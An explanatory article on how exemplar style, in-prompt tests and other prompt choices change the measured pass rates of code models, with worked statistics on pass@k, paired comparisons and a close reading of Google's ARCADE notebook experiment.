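# How the style of a prompt changes a code model's measured accuracy, and what that means for capability evaluations

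## What a pass rate measures and what a prompt contains

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs. Given a text prompt, the model extends it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until it has written a program. Researchers compare code models by their pass rates. They give each model the same set of programming problems, run the programs it writes, and report the percentage of problems solved.

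A pass rate depends on the prompt as well as on the model. In 2022 and 2023, researchers at Google put solved examples before the same set of problems, varied the programming style of the examples, and found that one model's pass rate changed with the style. Interpreting that change requires knowing how a benchmark calculates a pass rate and which parts of the test the experimenter chose.

### How a coding benchmark checks a program

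HumanEval is the standard example. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote its 164 Python problems by hand for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Each problem supplies the first line of a function and a short description of what the function should do, and the model writes the rest. A script then runs the function on an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and the function counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

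Earlier benchmarks compared the program's text with a reference solution, but many different programs can do the same thing. Chen and colleagues checked BLEU, one such text-matching score, and found that wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones. Running the code avoids this problem, though a wrong program can still pass if there are too few tests. HumanEval+, a later version of the benchmark, therefore adds about 764 tests to each problem.

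Some programming tasks have no function for tests to call. A data analyst working in a notebook (a document that mixes text, code and results) wants a table or a number back. In *Natural Language to Code Generation in Interactive Data Science Notebooks*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) therefore compared the generated program's output with that of a reference solution. They accepted a table with extra columns if it contained every column of the reference table. Some leniency was necessary because about 45% of the requests in a sample they examined left the form of the answer open.

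### The parts of a prompt

Four parts of a prompt matter most for code. The instruction states the task. The context is what the program has to fit, such as earlier code or the column names of a table. Exemplars are solved problems placed before the one to be solved; a few-shot prompt has a few of them and a zero-shot prompt has none. The output format specifies how the model should deliver its answer, such as bare code or code inside a JSON object (JSON is a common format for exchanging data between programs).

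Prompts in working software have much the same parts. Mao, He and Chen (2025), in *From Prompts to Templates*, sorted the contents of 2,163 prompt templates from open-source applications into seven components: the four above plus a role for the model, a workflow, and constraints such as a maximum length. The names vary a good deal between guides, and the instruction in one may be the goal or the directive in another. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, compiled a vocabulary of 33 terms partly because usage in the field conflicts.

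How much of this a prompt has to spell out depends on the model's training. A base model has learned only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on requests and suitable responses, so it tends to carry out an instruction instead of merely continuing it. A reasoning model has been trained to write intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer, even when the prompt doesn't request it. For a base model, exemplars largely replace instructions, because the most likely continuation of four solved problems in one style is a fifth in that style.

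### One task in two styles

Suppose a library keeps its overdue loans in a table, using pandas, the usual Python library for tables:

```python
import pandas as pd

loans = pd.DataFrame({
    "branch":    ["North", "North", "Harbour", "Harbour", "Mill"],
    "days_late": [3, 20, 16, 30, 0],
    "fine":      [1, 4, 3, 6, 0],
})
```

The request is: "Total fines per branch for books more than 14 days late, largest first." Many programmers would chain the operations together in one line. Code in this common style is what the Google researchers called vanilla code:

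```python
loans[loans["days_late"] > 14].groupby("branch")["fine"].sum().sort_values(ascending=False)
```

Step-by-step code does the same work in several short lines and stores each intermediate result under a name:

```python
late = loans[loans["days_late"] > 14]
fines_by_branch = late.groupby("branch")["fine"].sum()
result = fines_by_branch.sort_values(ascending=False)
result
```

Both programs drop the two loans that are not late enough, add up the remaining fines, and return Harbour with 9 and North with 4. Python would ignore any explanatory comments added above the lines of the second version. A check on outputs therefore always gives the two versions the same mark, so exemplars in one style can raise a model's pass rate only by changing which programs the model writes.

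The task is also ambiguous. Mill has no late books, and the request doesn't specify whether to list Mill with a total of 0 or leave Mill out. A program that lists Mill would fail against this reference answer, even under the lenient rule of Yin and colleagues, because the extra row changes the columns themselves.

### Temperature and greedy decoding

A model can give different answers to the same prompt. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it picks one. The temperature setting, T, controls how likely the software is to pick a less probable token. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at T = 1, these become roughly 65%, 28% and 7% at T = 0.8. At T = 0.2, the first token's probability rises to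 97% and the third's falls almost to zero. Greedy decoding is the limit of this process as T approaches 0. The software always picks the most probable token, so in principle every run of a prompt yields the same program.

The best temperature depends on how many attempts the model gets at each problem. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues got the best results at 0.2 when the model had one attempt, and at 0.8 when it had a hundred and needed only one success. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only one of many has to succeed but hurts when the model has a single attempt.

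Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to remove noise from a measurement, because doing so changes what is being measured. If a model answers a true-or-false question correctly with probability 55%, greedy decoding makes it right every time, while at 45% it becomes wrong every time. In one of Miller's worked examples, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 alone raises the expected score from two thirds to three quarters.

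### Pass@k

Since a model can make many attempts, researchers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs for a problem is correct, averaged over the problems. The value of k makes a large difference on hard problems. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a single program from their model Codex had a 0.5% chance of being correct, so a hundred independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of producing at least one correct program.

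If p is the probability that one attempt succeeds, then pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nobody knows p, though, and it has to come from a finite number of attempts. The obvious method is to draw k programs and see whether any of them works, but that yields a bare yes or no per problem and is very noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw n programs, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

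pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k programs, out of the n drawn, that contain only failures. Any particular set of k independent attempts consists entirely of failures with probability (1 − p)^k, so the fraction averages out to exactly that, and the estimate is unbiased. (Plugging c/n into the formula for a known p looks equivalent, but it gives values that are too low on average.)

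The Google researchers drew n = 50 programs per problem and reported pass@k up to k = 30. With one correct program among the 50, a set of 30 misses it only if it lies among the 20 left out, which happens 20/50 = 40% of the time. Pass@30 is therefore 60%. With five correct programs, all five have to lie among the 20 left out:

(20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 0.7%

so pass@30 is about 99%. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n.

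| Correct programs out of 50 | pass@1 | pass@30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 2% | 60% |
| 2 | 4% | 84% |
| 3 | 6% | 94% |
| 5 | 10% | 99% |

Nearly all of the rise in a problem's pass@30 comes between zero and three correct programs out of 50. A prompt can therefore raise a benchmark's pass@30 a lot without increasing the share of programs that are correct, if it spreads the successes over more problems. Suppose a benchmark has two problems. Under one prompt, the model gets 10 of 50 programs right on the first problem and none on the second. Under another, it gets 5 right on each. Pass@1 is 10% under both prompts, but pass@30 is 50% under the first and 99% under the second.

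The estimate can be rough for a single problem. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the true pass@30 is about 45%. But a set of 50 attempts has a 36% chance of containing no successes, which gives an estimate of 0%, and a 37% chance of containing exactly one, which gives 60%. Averaging over hundreds of problems removes most of this error. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), which analysed the estimator's sampling error, recommends an n of at least two to four times k, so 50 programs are too few for k = 30. The formula also assumes that the n programs are independent draws from the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises the misuse of n as the number of tests run on one program, which makes the result meaningless as a pass@k.

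Pass@k also relies on tests to identify which of the k programs works, and users often don't have such tests. Chen and colleagues found that a further-trained version of Codex produced at least one correct program in 100 attempts for 77.5% of the problems. When they picked one of the 100 without running the tests, choosing the program with the highest average token probability, it was correct for 44.5% of the problems.

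### Error bars, and comparing two prompts

A benchmark contains a limited number of problems, and a different but equally good selection would have produced a somewhat different score. With one attempt per problem, the standard error of a pass rate p over N problems is √(p(1−p)/N). For a model that solves half of HumanEval this comes to √(0.5 × 0.5 / 164), or 3.9 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval runs almost 8 points either way. (When each problem has a fractional score, as with an estimated pass@30, this formula tends to overstate the error, and Miller uses the observed spread of the scores instead.)

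Treating two such scores as unrelated measurements makes a difference between them hard to establish. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates that two models near 50% on HumanEval would have to differ by 11 points to reach the conventional threshold of significance. But the two scores come from the same problems, and a problem that is hard under one prompt is usually hard under the other. A paired comparison takes the difference on each problem, which cancels out the shared difficulty.

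Suppose prompt A solves 118 of 164 problems (72%) and prompt B solves 104 (63%). If the two scores are treated as independent, they differ by 8.5 points with a standard error of 5.1, a gap that chance could easily explain. But suppose both prompts solve the same 98 problems, while A alone solves another 20 and B alone solves another 6. Only those 26 problems show which prompt is better. Comparing the prompts problem by problem reduces the standard error of the difference to 3.0 points, which makes the gap hard to attribute to chance. McNemar's test uses the same two counts, 20 and 6. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to compare prompts on HumanEval+.

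Averaging over several attempts per problem makes even smaller differences detectable. Wang puts the smallest detectable difference on HumanEval at about 8 points for a paired comparison with one attempt per problem, and at 2 to 4 points for a paired comparison with averaging. Many prompt effects in the literature are about that size, so whether a study can detect them can depend heavily on which comparison it ran.

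### A score and a capability

None of these error bars accounts for the choice of prompt. A thousand more attempts under the same prompt would give a very precise score for that prompt without showing how the model would score under a different one. Wang lists prompt formatting among the sources of noise in an evaluation, but an experimenter can measure that noise only by changing the format.

A score therefore measures a model together with a prompt and a sampling rule (temperature, number of attempts and length limit), for a given set of problems and a given check. A claim about capability is a claim that the model itself can solve problems of a certain kind. A different prompt can easily change the score without changing the model. *StoryCoder* (Jang, Han and Yoo, 2026) rewrote programming problems as short narratives and tested models on them without further training. On 105 HumanEval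 problems, the pass@10 of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, rose from 64% with the original wording to 83% with the narratives.

The small model may not have had the higher capability all along, because some of the problem-solving may have happened in the prompt. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the narratives and had to choose a suitable type of algorithm before writing each one. The sampling temperature may also have mattered. Jang and colleagues used 0.2, at which ten attempts at one fixed wording tend to be similar, while the narratives added variety of their own.

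A high score is also stronger evidence about a model's capability than a low one. If the model has not memorised the solutions and the prompt does not give away the answer, a high score shows that the model can do the task at least that often. A low score shows only how the model performed with that prompt, and another prompt might have raised it. Evaluators call the difference between the measured score and the score a better prompt would produce the elicitation gap.

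## 2021 to 2022: the first code models and the first signs that prompts move scores

In July and August 2021, OpenAI and Google each published a large study of language models that write Python. OpenAI prompted Codex with an unfinished function to complete, while Google usually showed its models a few solved problems before the new one.

### Codex and buggy exemplars

OpenAI trained Codex on 159 GB of Python files from GitHub. A HumanEval prompt looks like the top of such a file, and Codex continued it. Codex would have gone on to write more functions, so the surrounding software cut it off. The largest version solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt at each.

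Chen and colleagues also tested Codex on prompts that already contained faulty code. They took 30 HumanEval problems and wrote a solution with a subtle bug for each, such as an off-by-one count. Before each problem Codex had to solve, they put three solved examples, either all correct or all buggy. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with model size. An instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no examples than with three correct ones.

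We would expect a base model to continue three buggy functions with a fourth. A larger model is better at predicting how a file continues, so it should also reproduce the bugs more reliably. Another possible explanation is that the buggy examples were so unusual that they disrupted the model's predictions. Chen and colleagues thought this unlikely, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common mistakes.

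"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" (2021) concluded that Codex could write better code than it often did. The paper considers a model capable of a task if prompt engineering or a small amount of fine-tuning can get it to do the task by using an ability it already has, rather than by adding a new one.

### How far the choice of exemplars moved scores

Google had trained its models on web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia, and the only code in that data came from the web pages. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) tested them on Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a new benchmark of 974 short Python tasks. Each prompt described a task and listed three tests that the function had to pass. The largest model wrote 80 programs for each of 500 problems, and a problem counted as solved if any of them passed.

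Without exemplars, the model solved 43.2% of the problems. One exemplar raised this to 55.2% and two raised it to 59.0%, but a third made no further difference (58.4%). The share of individual programs that were correct rose from 10% with no exemplars to 17% with three. The first exemplar may not account for all of the initial increase because, according to a note on these results, the prompts without exemplars gave only the function name.

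The choice of exemplar problems also mattered. In tests by Austin and colleagues, the model solved about 60% of the tasks with the best set of exemplars and far fewer with many others. Failed programs often referred to an irrelevant data structure from one of the exemplars. Some sets led the model to write long, repetitive programs that didn't fit into its 512-token window, and doubling the window didn't fix this. Short prompts with compact exemplars that used external libraries seemed to work best. Such exemplars are closer to vanilla code than to step-by-step code, but the impression that they worked best came from reading the outputs, not from a controlled comparison of styles.

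The model also solved different problems with different exemplars. With one set, it solved 19 problems that it missed with the best set. Counting a problem as solved if the model solved it with any of the sets raised the share of problems solved from 59.6% to 66.4%. Some of that gain probably came from the extra attempts, since each new set added more programs per problem.

The wording of the problems also affected scores. Austin and colleagues checked 100 problems by hand and rewrote some of them. The largest model solved 63% of the original set and 79% of the edited set. Many of the edits supplied missing details, such as the output format, but others corrected the tests, so the 16-point gain reflects a better benchmark as well as better prompts. About two of the 16 newly solved problems had no edits, which gives some idea of the noise.

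### Putting the tests in the prompt

In *Training and Evaluating a Jupyter Notebook Data Science Assistant*, Chandel, Clement and colleagues (2022) report a much larger jump with JuPyT5, a small model they trained on public notebooks from GitHub. They tested it on 1,119 problems from university coursework. In each problem, one notebook cell (a block of text or code) describes the task, the student fills in the next cell, and a third contains tests that grade the answer.

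Chandel and colleagues trained one version of the model to fill in a cell from the three cells before it, and another to fill it in from those three cells and the one after it. In the coursework, the cell after the answer was the test cell.

| Input to JuPyT5 | pass@1 | pass@100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three preceding cells | 11.2% | 37.9% |
| Three preceding cells and the test cell | 33.4% | 77.5% |

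A single attempt with the test cell did almost as well as a hundred without it. Chandel and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that the tests show what the program has to do. The second is that, without them, the model tended to write its own tests after its answer, and these were sometimes wrong. A wrong test can stop the program with an error even when the answer is correct.

The test cell changes the task as well as the prompt. In the library example, the request left unclear whether the table should include Mill, the branch with no late books, but a test that requires exactly two rows would settle it. A test can also reveal the name under which the answer must be stored, and a correct calculation stored under another name would fail. With these details, the model no longer has to infer what the teacher wanted, so the two pass rates measure somewhat different skills. A model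 can also pass tests shown in the prompt without solving the problem. Austin and colleagues occasionally saw this. When they asked for a function that recognises Woodall numbers (a sequence that begins 1, 7, 23), their model wrote one that accepted only 383, the single positive case in the tests.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the two versions of JuPyT5 were trained separately. *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) made a cleaner comparison by giving one model, OpenAI's code-davinci-002, the same English problems with and without a test in the prompt. The problems came from ODEX, a benchmark the paper introduced, which has 945 problems in English, Spanish, Japanese and Russian from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. One test raised pass@1 from 47.2% to 63.4%, and including all the tests raised it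 only to 64.8%. The first test seems to supply most of the missing information. This fits an earlier result from Austin and colleagues, whose model solved only three more problems with three tests in the prompt than with one.

### Reasoning before the answer

In January 2022, another Google group published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which added the working between the question and the answer in each maths exemplar. One test question concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the exemplars gave only questions and answers, but when they included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

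Eight such exemplars more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 model and Google's largest PaLM model on GSM8K, a benchmark of maths word problems. The method helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and scored lower than they did with ordinary exemplars. On one-step problems, even large models gained little or nothing.

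Wei and colleagues tested several explanations by changing the exemplars again:

- Perhaps the model only needed more tokens, and so more computation, before answering. When it wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, its score stayed about the same as with ordinary exemplars.
- Perhaps the reasoning reminded the model of relevant knowledge. In that case it should also help when it comes after the answer, but it didn't.
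- Perhaps the equation did all the work. Writing only the equation before the answer helped on problems of one or two steps, but not much on GSM8K.

These results suggest that the model used the intermediate steps to reach its answer, at least on the harder problems.

A few months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) reported a similar effect without any exemplars. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" before each answer significantly raised scores on a range of reasoning benchmarks, four of them arithmetic. Kojima took the sentence's success across quite different tasks as a hint that simple prompting could draw broad, untapped abilities out of language models.

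There were good reasons to expect similar gains in code. Code models were weak at multi-step problems, where a chain of thought had helped most. Chen and colleagues had built artificial tasks by stringing together simple operations, such as converting a text to lower case and then removing every third character. Each added operation cut Codex's pass rate by a factor of two to three. A programmer who can chain two such operations can usually chain five, so Codex's difficulty seemed to lie in handling many steps at once. Splitting the work into steps was an obvious remedy to try, and it had been tried with programs before. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes "scratchpads", an earlier method, focused particularly on programs, in which a model writes out intermediate computations.

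The analogy with maths was imperfect, though, because a program is already a list of steps and the computer carries them out, so the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic. Writing short named steps didn't guarantee correct code either. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the task was to add 3 to y, subtract 4 from both x and w, and return the product of all four numbers. Codex wrote three lines that each stored a result under a name, but it didn't subtract anything from w and returned the product of only two of the numbers. Prompts that apply the idea more directly, by asking a model for a plan in words before the code, followed from 2023.

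### Did more exemplars help?

If exemplars show a model what to do, more of them might be expected to help more. ODEX offered a test of this on three OpenAI code models, with zero to three exemplars in the prompt. On the 439 English problems the results were:

| Model | pass@1, no exemplars | One | Two | Three | pass@10, no exemplars | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| code-cushman-001 | 31.9% | 37.9% | 37.3% | 39.9% | 68.8% | 67.0% |
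| code-davinci-001 | 33.6% | 43.1% | 44.3% | 43.6% | 67.4% | 69.5% |
| code-davinci-002 | 47.2% | 46.3% | 47.3% | 48.2% | 73.1% | 72.7% |

The two weaker models gained 8 and 10 points in pass@1, mostly from the first exemplar. The strongest, code-davinci-002, gained 1 point and showed no consistent pattern in the other languages. With three exemplars instead of none, its pass@1 was 3 points lower in Spanish and 2.5 points lower in Russian, but almost 5 points higher in Japanese. (The published Japanese result for one exemplar is identical to the English one in every column, probably by mistake.) There were only 90 Spanish and 164 Japanese problems, so differences of this size may well be chance.

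Code-cushman-001 wrote correct programs more often after three exemplars, but it solved no more problems in ten attempts (pass@10) than it had without them. The exemplars apparently made it more reliable on problems that it could already solve some of the time. On MBPP, however, Austin and colleagues had found that exemplars also raised the share of problems solved at least once in 80 attempts. Their model had seen much less code in training, so it may have learned more from the exemplars about the expected form of an answer. Code-davinci-002 may have gained little because it needed no demonstration of the format, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

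Much smaller changes to the prompt sometimes had larger effects. CodeGen, another family of code models, was very sensitive to whitespace at the end of the prompt. Deleting it raised the pass@1 of the 6.1-billion-parameter version on the English problems from 12.0% to 34.5%. Wang and colleagues suspect that CodeGen's training text had no such whitespace. Code-davinci-002 lost about 4 points when they replaced a function name made from a serial number, such as f_3844801, with a short summary of the request, although one might have expected a descriptive name to help.

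### The view at the end of 2022

By the end of 2022, many researchers saw a prompt as a way to bring out an ability that a model already had. Wei and colleagues used the word "elicits" in their title, Kojima wrote of capabilities that prompting might extract, and the Codex study's definition of capability relied on the same assumption. For code, the best-supported advice was to include at least one test and, with an older model, at least one exemplar, though it was much less clear what the exemplars should look like.

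In maths, the style of the exemplars mattered less than the presence of reasoning. Wei and colleagues had three people write the working for the same eight problems, and one of them also wrote a terser version. The scores varied, but every version beat exemplars without reasoning by a wide margin. None of the earlier code studies had run the equivalent experiment. Chen and colleagues had varied the correctness of the exemplars, Austin and colleagues the choice of problems, and Wang and colleagues the number of exemplars. The Google notebook experiment kept the exemplar problems the same and varied the style of their solutions.

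## The notebook experiment of 2022 and 2023: four styles of exemplar compared

In December 2022, Yin and colleagues posted a preprint about ARCADE, a benchmark of data-analysis problems, and PaChiNCo, a model for solving them, both built at Google. They published a revised version in July 2023 with slightly different numbers. The results below come from the published version, except for a few comparisons with the preprint. The comparison of exemplar styles is a small part of the paper.

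### The benchmark and the model

An ARCADE problem consists of the first part of a notebook and a short request, and the model has to write the next cell using pandas. In one notebook with a table of video games, one request is for the year in which the most-played game joined the catalogue, and the next is for a count of well-rated games in each month of "that year". The model has to use the earlier cells to work out which year that is.

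The 1,078 problems form two groups:

- **Existing Tasks** are 417 problems from notebooks on GitHub. Freelance data scientists cleaned up the notebooks and wrote requests for code that was already there.
- **New Tasks** are 661 problems that the freelancers wrote from scratch. They used 70 tables that had appeared since February 2022 on Kaggle, a data-science site, and made one notebook for each.

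(The published text also mentions 660 New Tasks, but only 661 fits the total. The preprint had 1,082 problems, 422 of them Existing Tasks and 660 New Tasks.)

Yin and colleagues added the New Tasks because a model may have seen the GitHub notebooks, or close copies of them, during training. The New Tasks are also harder. Their reference solutions use 5.8 pandas calls on average, compared with 4.3 for the Existing Tasks. Without exemplars, PaChiNCo's pass@30 was 78.3% on Existing Tasks and 47.7% on New Tasks.

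ARCADE has no unit tests. Its output check accepts extra columns and treats different containers, such as a list and a single table column, as equal if they hold the same values. Some acceptable answers still fail. One request was for the number of front-facing and left-facing trees in a park. The model's program returned one total, while the reference solution gave two separate counts. Yin and colleagues examined 50 programs that ran without an error but were marked wrong. They attributed 19% of the failures to ambiguous requests, 6% to an overly strict check, and 6% to mistakes in the benchmark.

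PaChiNCo is a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, Google's general language model. Google trained it further on 64 billion tokens of Python code and then on 3.8 million notebooks. Pass@30 on New Tasks rose from 26.4% to 40.7% after the Python code and to 47.7% after the notebooks. Google trained PaChiNCo only to continue text, so it is a base model and should tend to copy the style of its exemplars.

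### What the prompts contained

The baseline prompt has no exemplars. It contains up to 900 tokens of the notebook, including a description of the table that lists each column with an example value. For the library table used earlier, the description would be something like "branch (North), days_late (3), fine (1)".

The baseline prompt often contains solved problems. A New Tasks notebook has about nine problems, and the prompt for each one includes the earlier requests and the freelancers' correct solutions, as far as they fit. By the fifth problem, the prompt may contain four worked solutions that use the same table. The baseline is therefore zero-shot only in the sense that the researchers added no exemplars.

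The few-shot prompts put up to 1,200 tokens in front of the notebook. These begin with an instruction to answer as a professional data scientist, followed by four exemplars. Each exemplar has its own small table, a description of it, a request and a solution. The solutions came in four styles:

1. Vanilla code.
2. Step-by-step code.
3. Step-by-step code with a preamble. The preamble also opens the cell that the model has to complete.
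4. Step-by-step code with the preamble and an explanation of each step in a comment.

In the fourth style, the solution to the library problem would look like this:

```python
# Solution: Let's solve this problem step-by-step.
# Step 1: Keep the loans that are more than 14 days late
late = loans[loans["days_late"] > 14]
# Step 2: Add up the fines for each branch
fines_by_branch = late.groupby("branch")["fine"].sum()
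# Step 3: Put the largest total first
result = fines_by_branch.sort_values(ascending=False)
```

Without the three step comments, this is the third style. Without the sentence in the first line as well, it is the second.

The vanilla and step-by-step exemplars differed less than their names suggest. In one set of four exemplars, two have identical code in both styles. One of these counts male and female employees born in 1992 in three lines, and the other looks up the population of California in one line. Yin and colleagues included the California problem so that the model would not write overly complex programs for easy requests. The styles do differ in an exemplar that asks for the most expensive phone of each brand. The vanilla solution is a single line, while the step-by-step solution takes four lines to group the phones by brand, find the highest price in each group, fetch those rows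 and pick three columns. Across the set, the vanilla solutions total 7 lines of code and the step-by-step solutions total 11.

For each style, Yin and colleagues wrote three sets of exemplars and averaged the results. The styles used the same exemplar problems, so the choice of problems can't explain a difference between styles. But the first two sets in the appendix are identical, so either this is a printing mistake or the average counts one set twice. The third set shares two of its four problems with them.

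Yin and colleagues put little effort into refining the prompts, and wrote them before they had collected 70% of the benchmark's problems. They therefore probably didn't tune one style to the test, which would have been an easy way to get a misleading gain.

### Results on New Tasks

PaChiNCo generated 50 programs per problem at a temperature of 0.8. The "more context" prompt filled the exemplars' space with extra cells from the notebook.

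| Prompt | pass@30 | Lines of code | Tokens per line | Comment lines | pandas calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 47.7% | 2.3 | 21.1 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| Baseline with more context | 49.3% | 2.3 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| Vanilla exemplars | 49.9% | 2.4 | 20.8 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| Step-by-step exemplars | 51.9% | 3.2 | 17.8 | 0.1 | 5.6 |
| With preamble | 51.9% | 3.5 | 16.9 | 0.2 | 5.9 |
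| With preamble and explanations | 52.5% | 4.2 | 14.9 | 3.3 | 6.8 |

The exemplars changed how the model wrote code. Vanilla exemplars made little difference to the layout, because PaChiNCo already wrote chained code by default. Step-by-step exemplars raised the average program from 2.4 lines to 3.2 and shortened the lines. With explanations, the model wrote 4.2 lines of code and 3.3 lines of comments. The number of pandas calls also rose, from 5.3 with vanilla exemplars to 6.8 with explanations. The longer programs therefore did more, rather than just spreading the same operations over more lines, as in the two versions of the library program.

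The best few-shot prompt beat the baseline by 4.8 points, but switching to step-by-step code accounted for less than half of that gain. Vanilla exemplars contributed 2.2 points, step-by-step code added 2.0, and explanations added 0.6. The preamble did not improve pass@30.

Even the 2.2 points may not come from the exemplars themselves, because the few-shot prompts are also longer and include the instruction to answer as a data scientist. Filling the same space with more of the notebook gained 1.6 points, only 0.6 less than vanilla exemplars, so 1,200 tokens of vanilla exemplars helped about as much as 1,200 extra tokens of the notebook. Among prompts of the same maximum length, changing the exemplars' style made a bigger difference than replacing the extra notebook context with vanilla exemplars.

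The comparison between vanilla and step-by-step exemplars is the best controlled in the experiment, because the instruction, exemplar problems, model and temperature were the same and only the solutions differed. The difference was 2.0 points, a relative improvement of 4%.

### Could chance explain 2 points?

With 661 problems and a score near 50%, the standard error of a single score is √(0.519 × 0.481 / 661), or 1.9 points. If the vanilla and step-by-step scores came from unrelated sets of problems, their difference would have a standard error of 2.7 points. The gap would then need to be at least 5.4 points to be significant at the conventional 5% level, and a gap of 2.0 points could easily arise by chance.

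Both prompts were tested on the same problems, though, so a paired comparison is more appropriate. If each problem is counted as either solved or not, a gain of 2.0 points means that the model solved about 13 more problems with the step-by-step prompt than with the vanilla prompt. If it solved 28 problems only with the step-by-step prompt and 15 only with the vanilla prompt, the standard error of the difference is √43 / 661, or 1.0 points, and the gain is just significant. But if the counts were 56 and 43, the standard error would be 1.5 points and the gain could easily be chance. Yin and colleagues report only the averages, which fit either case.

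New Tasks has four times as many problems as HumanEval, so Wang's thresholds for a paired comparison fall by half, to about 4 points with one attempt per problem and 1 to 2 points when averaging over attempts. The thresholds are for pass@1 and are only a guide for pass@30, but they suggest that a gain of 2.0 points is near the limit of what the experiment could detect.

Averaging over three runs reduces one source of noise, the random draw of programs. This noise is greatest on problems where each program has about a 2% chance of being correct. There, a pass@30 estimate from 50 programs has a standard deviation of about 36 points. Even if all 661 problems were like this, the random draws would give the difference between two three-run averages a standard error of only 1.1 points. The real figure must be lower, because the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails on many problems.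 The random draws are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain.

Averaging removes less of the uncertainty that comes from the choice of problems and exemplars. The 661 problems come from only 70 notebooks, and problems about the same table may well succeed or fail together. If results within a notebook had a correlation of 0.1, the standard errors above would grow by about a third. Three sets of exemplars, two of them possibly identical, are also a small sample of those that someone might write. The size of the style effect might depend on which problems serve as exemplars, as it did for the scores of Austin and colleagues' model.

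The spread between the three runs would show how much the exemplars mattered. Yin and colleagues state in a checklist at the end of the paper that the appendix charts include error bars for the prompting experiments, but they give no numbers for the error bars in the text or tables and report no significance test.

In the preprint, the baseline's pass@30 on New Tasks was 48.6%, 0.9 points higher than in the published version. The order of the step-by-step styles also changed. Yin and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the preamble improved pass@30 and explanations left it about the same, but in the published version the preamble makes no difference and explanations help slightly. Given these changes, differences of less than a point between these styles are probably not worth interpreting.

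The advantage of step-by-step over vanilla exemplars is more consistent. All three step-by-step styles beat the vanilla style on New Tasks, but the comparisons share one vanilla score, so if that score were unusually low, all three would be misleading. On Existing Tasks, plain step-by-step exemplars again beat vanilla ones, by 1.2 points. The most plausible explanation is a small real advantage for this model and these exemplars, but the published averages can't establish it.

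### Which problems benefited

Yin and colleagues also broke down pass@30 by the number of pandas calls in the reference solution, which is a rough measure of difficulty:

| Problems | Baseline | Vanilla | Step-by-step | With preamble | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Tasks, 1–3 calls (97) | 57.4% | 58.1% | 60.4% | 59.7% | 57.8% |
| New Tasks, 4–6 calls (327) | 49.9% | 50.8% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 53.8% |
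| New Tasks, 7 or more (237) | 40.6% | 45.3% | 46.9% | 49.1% | 48.4% |
| Existing Tasks, 1–3 calls (178) | 85.2% | 86.1% | 88.4% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| Existing Tasks, 4–6 calls (174) | 79.6% | 81.9% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 81.5% |
| Existing Tasks, 7 or more (65) | 56.1% | 61.1% | 57.4% | 59.3% | 58.0% |

Yin and colleagues conclude that step-by-step prompting helped most on the hardest problems, and suggest that breaking a solution into steps may be valuable for complex programs. Comparison with the baseline supports their conclusion. On the hardest New Tasks, plain step-by-step exemplars scored 6.3 points above the baseline, twice the gain on the easier ones.

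The pattern disappears when step-by-step code is compared with vanilla exemplars. Its advantage was 2.3 points on the easiest New Tasks, 2.2 on the middle group and 1.6 on the hardest. Most of the 6.3-point gain on the hardest problems came from having exemplars at all. On the hardest Existing Tasks, vanilla exemplars did best, but with only 65 problems this means little. Adding the preamble raised the advantage over vanilla exemplars to 3.8 points on the hardest New Tasks, which gives some support to the idea that steps matter more on hard problems, but it also lowered the score in the two easier groups.

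The gain also depended on a problem's position in its notebook. On the first two problems of a notebook, step-by-step exemplars beat the baseline by 6 points. If this figure applies to New Tasks, where the first two problems make up about a fifth of the total, the average gain on later problems was about 3.7 points.

A larger gain at the start of a notebook makes sense because the model has little other context there. In a separate test without exemplars, Yin and colleagues reduced the notebook to the request and the table description, and pass@30 on New Tasks fell to 17%. With three cells of context it was 36%, and it levelled off after five to seven cells. Exemplars probably supply some of what the missing cells would have shown, such as how a request leads to a solution. Later in the notebook, the freelancers' own solutions show this. Those solutions may also weaken the effect of the exemplars'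 style, because they are closer to the model's answer and concern the same table.

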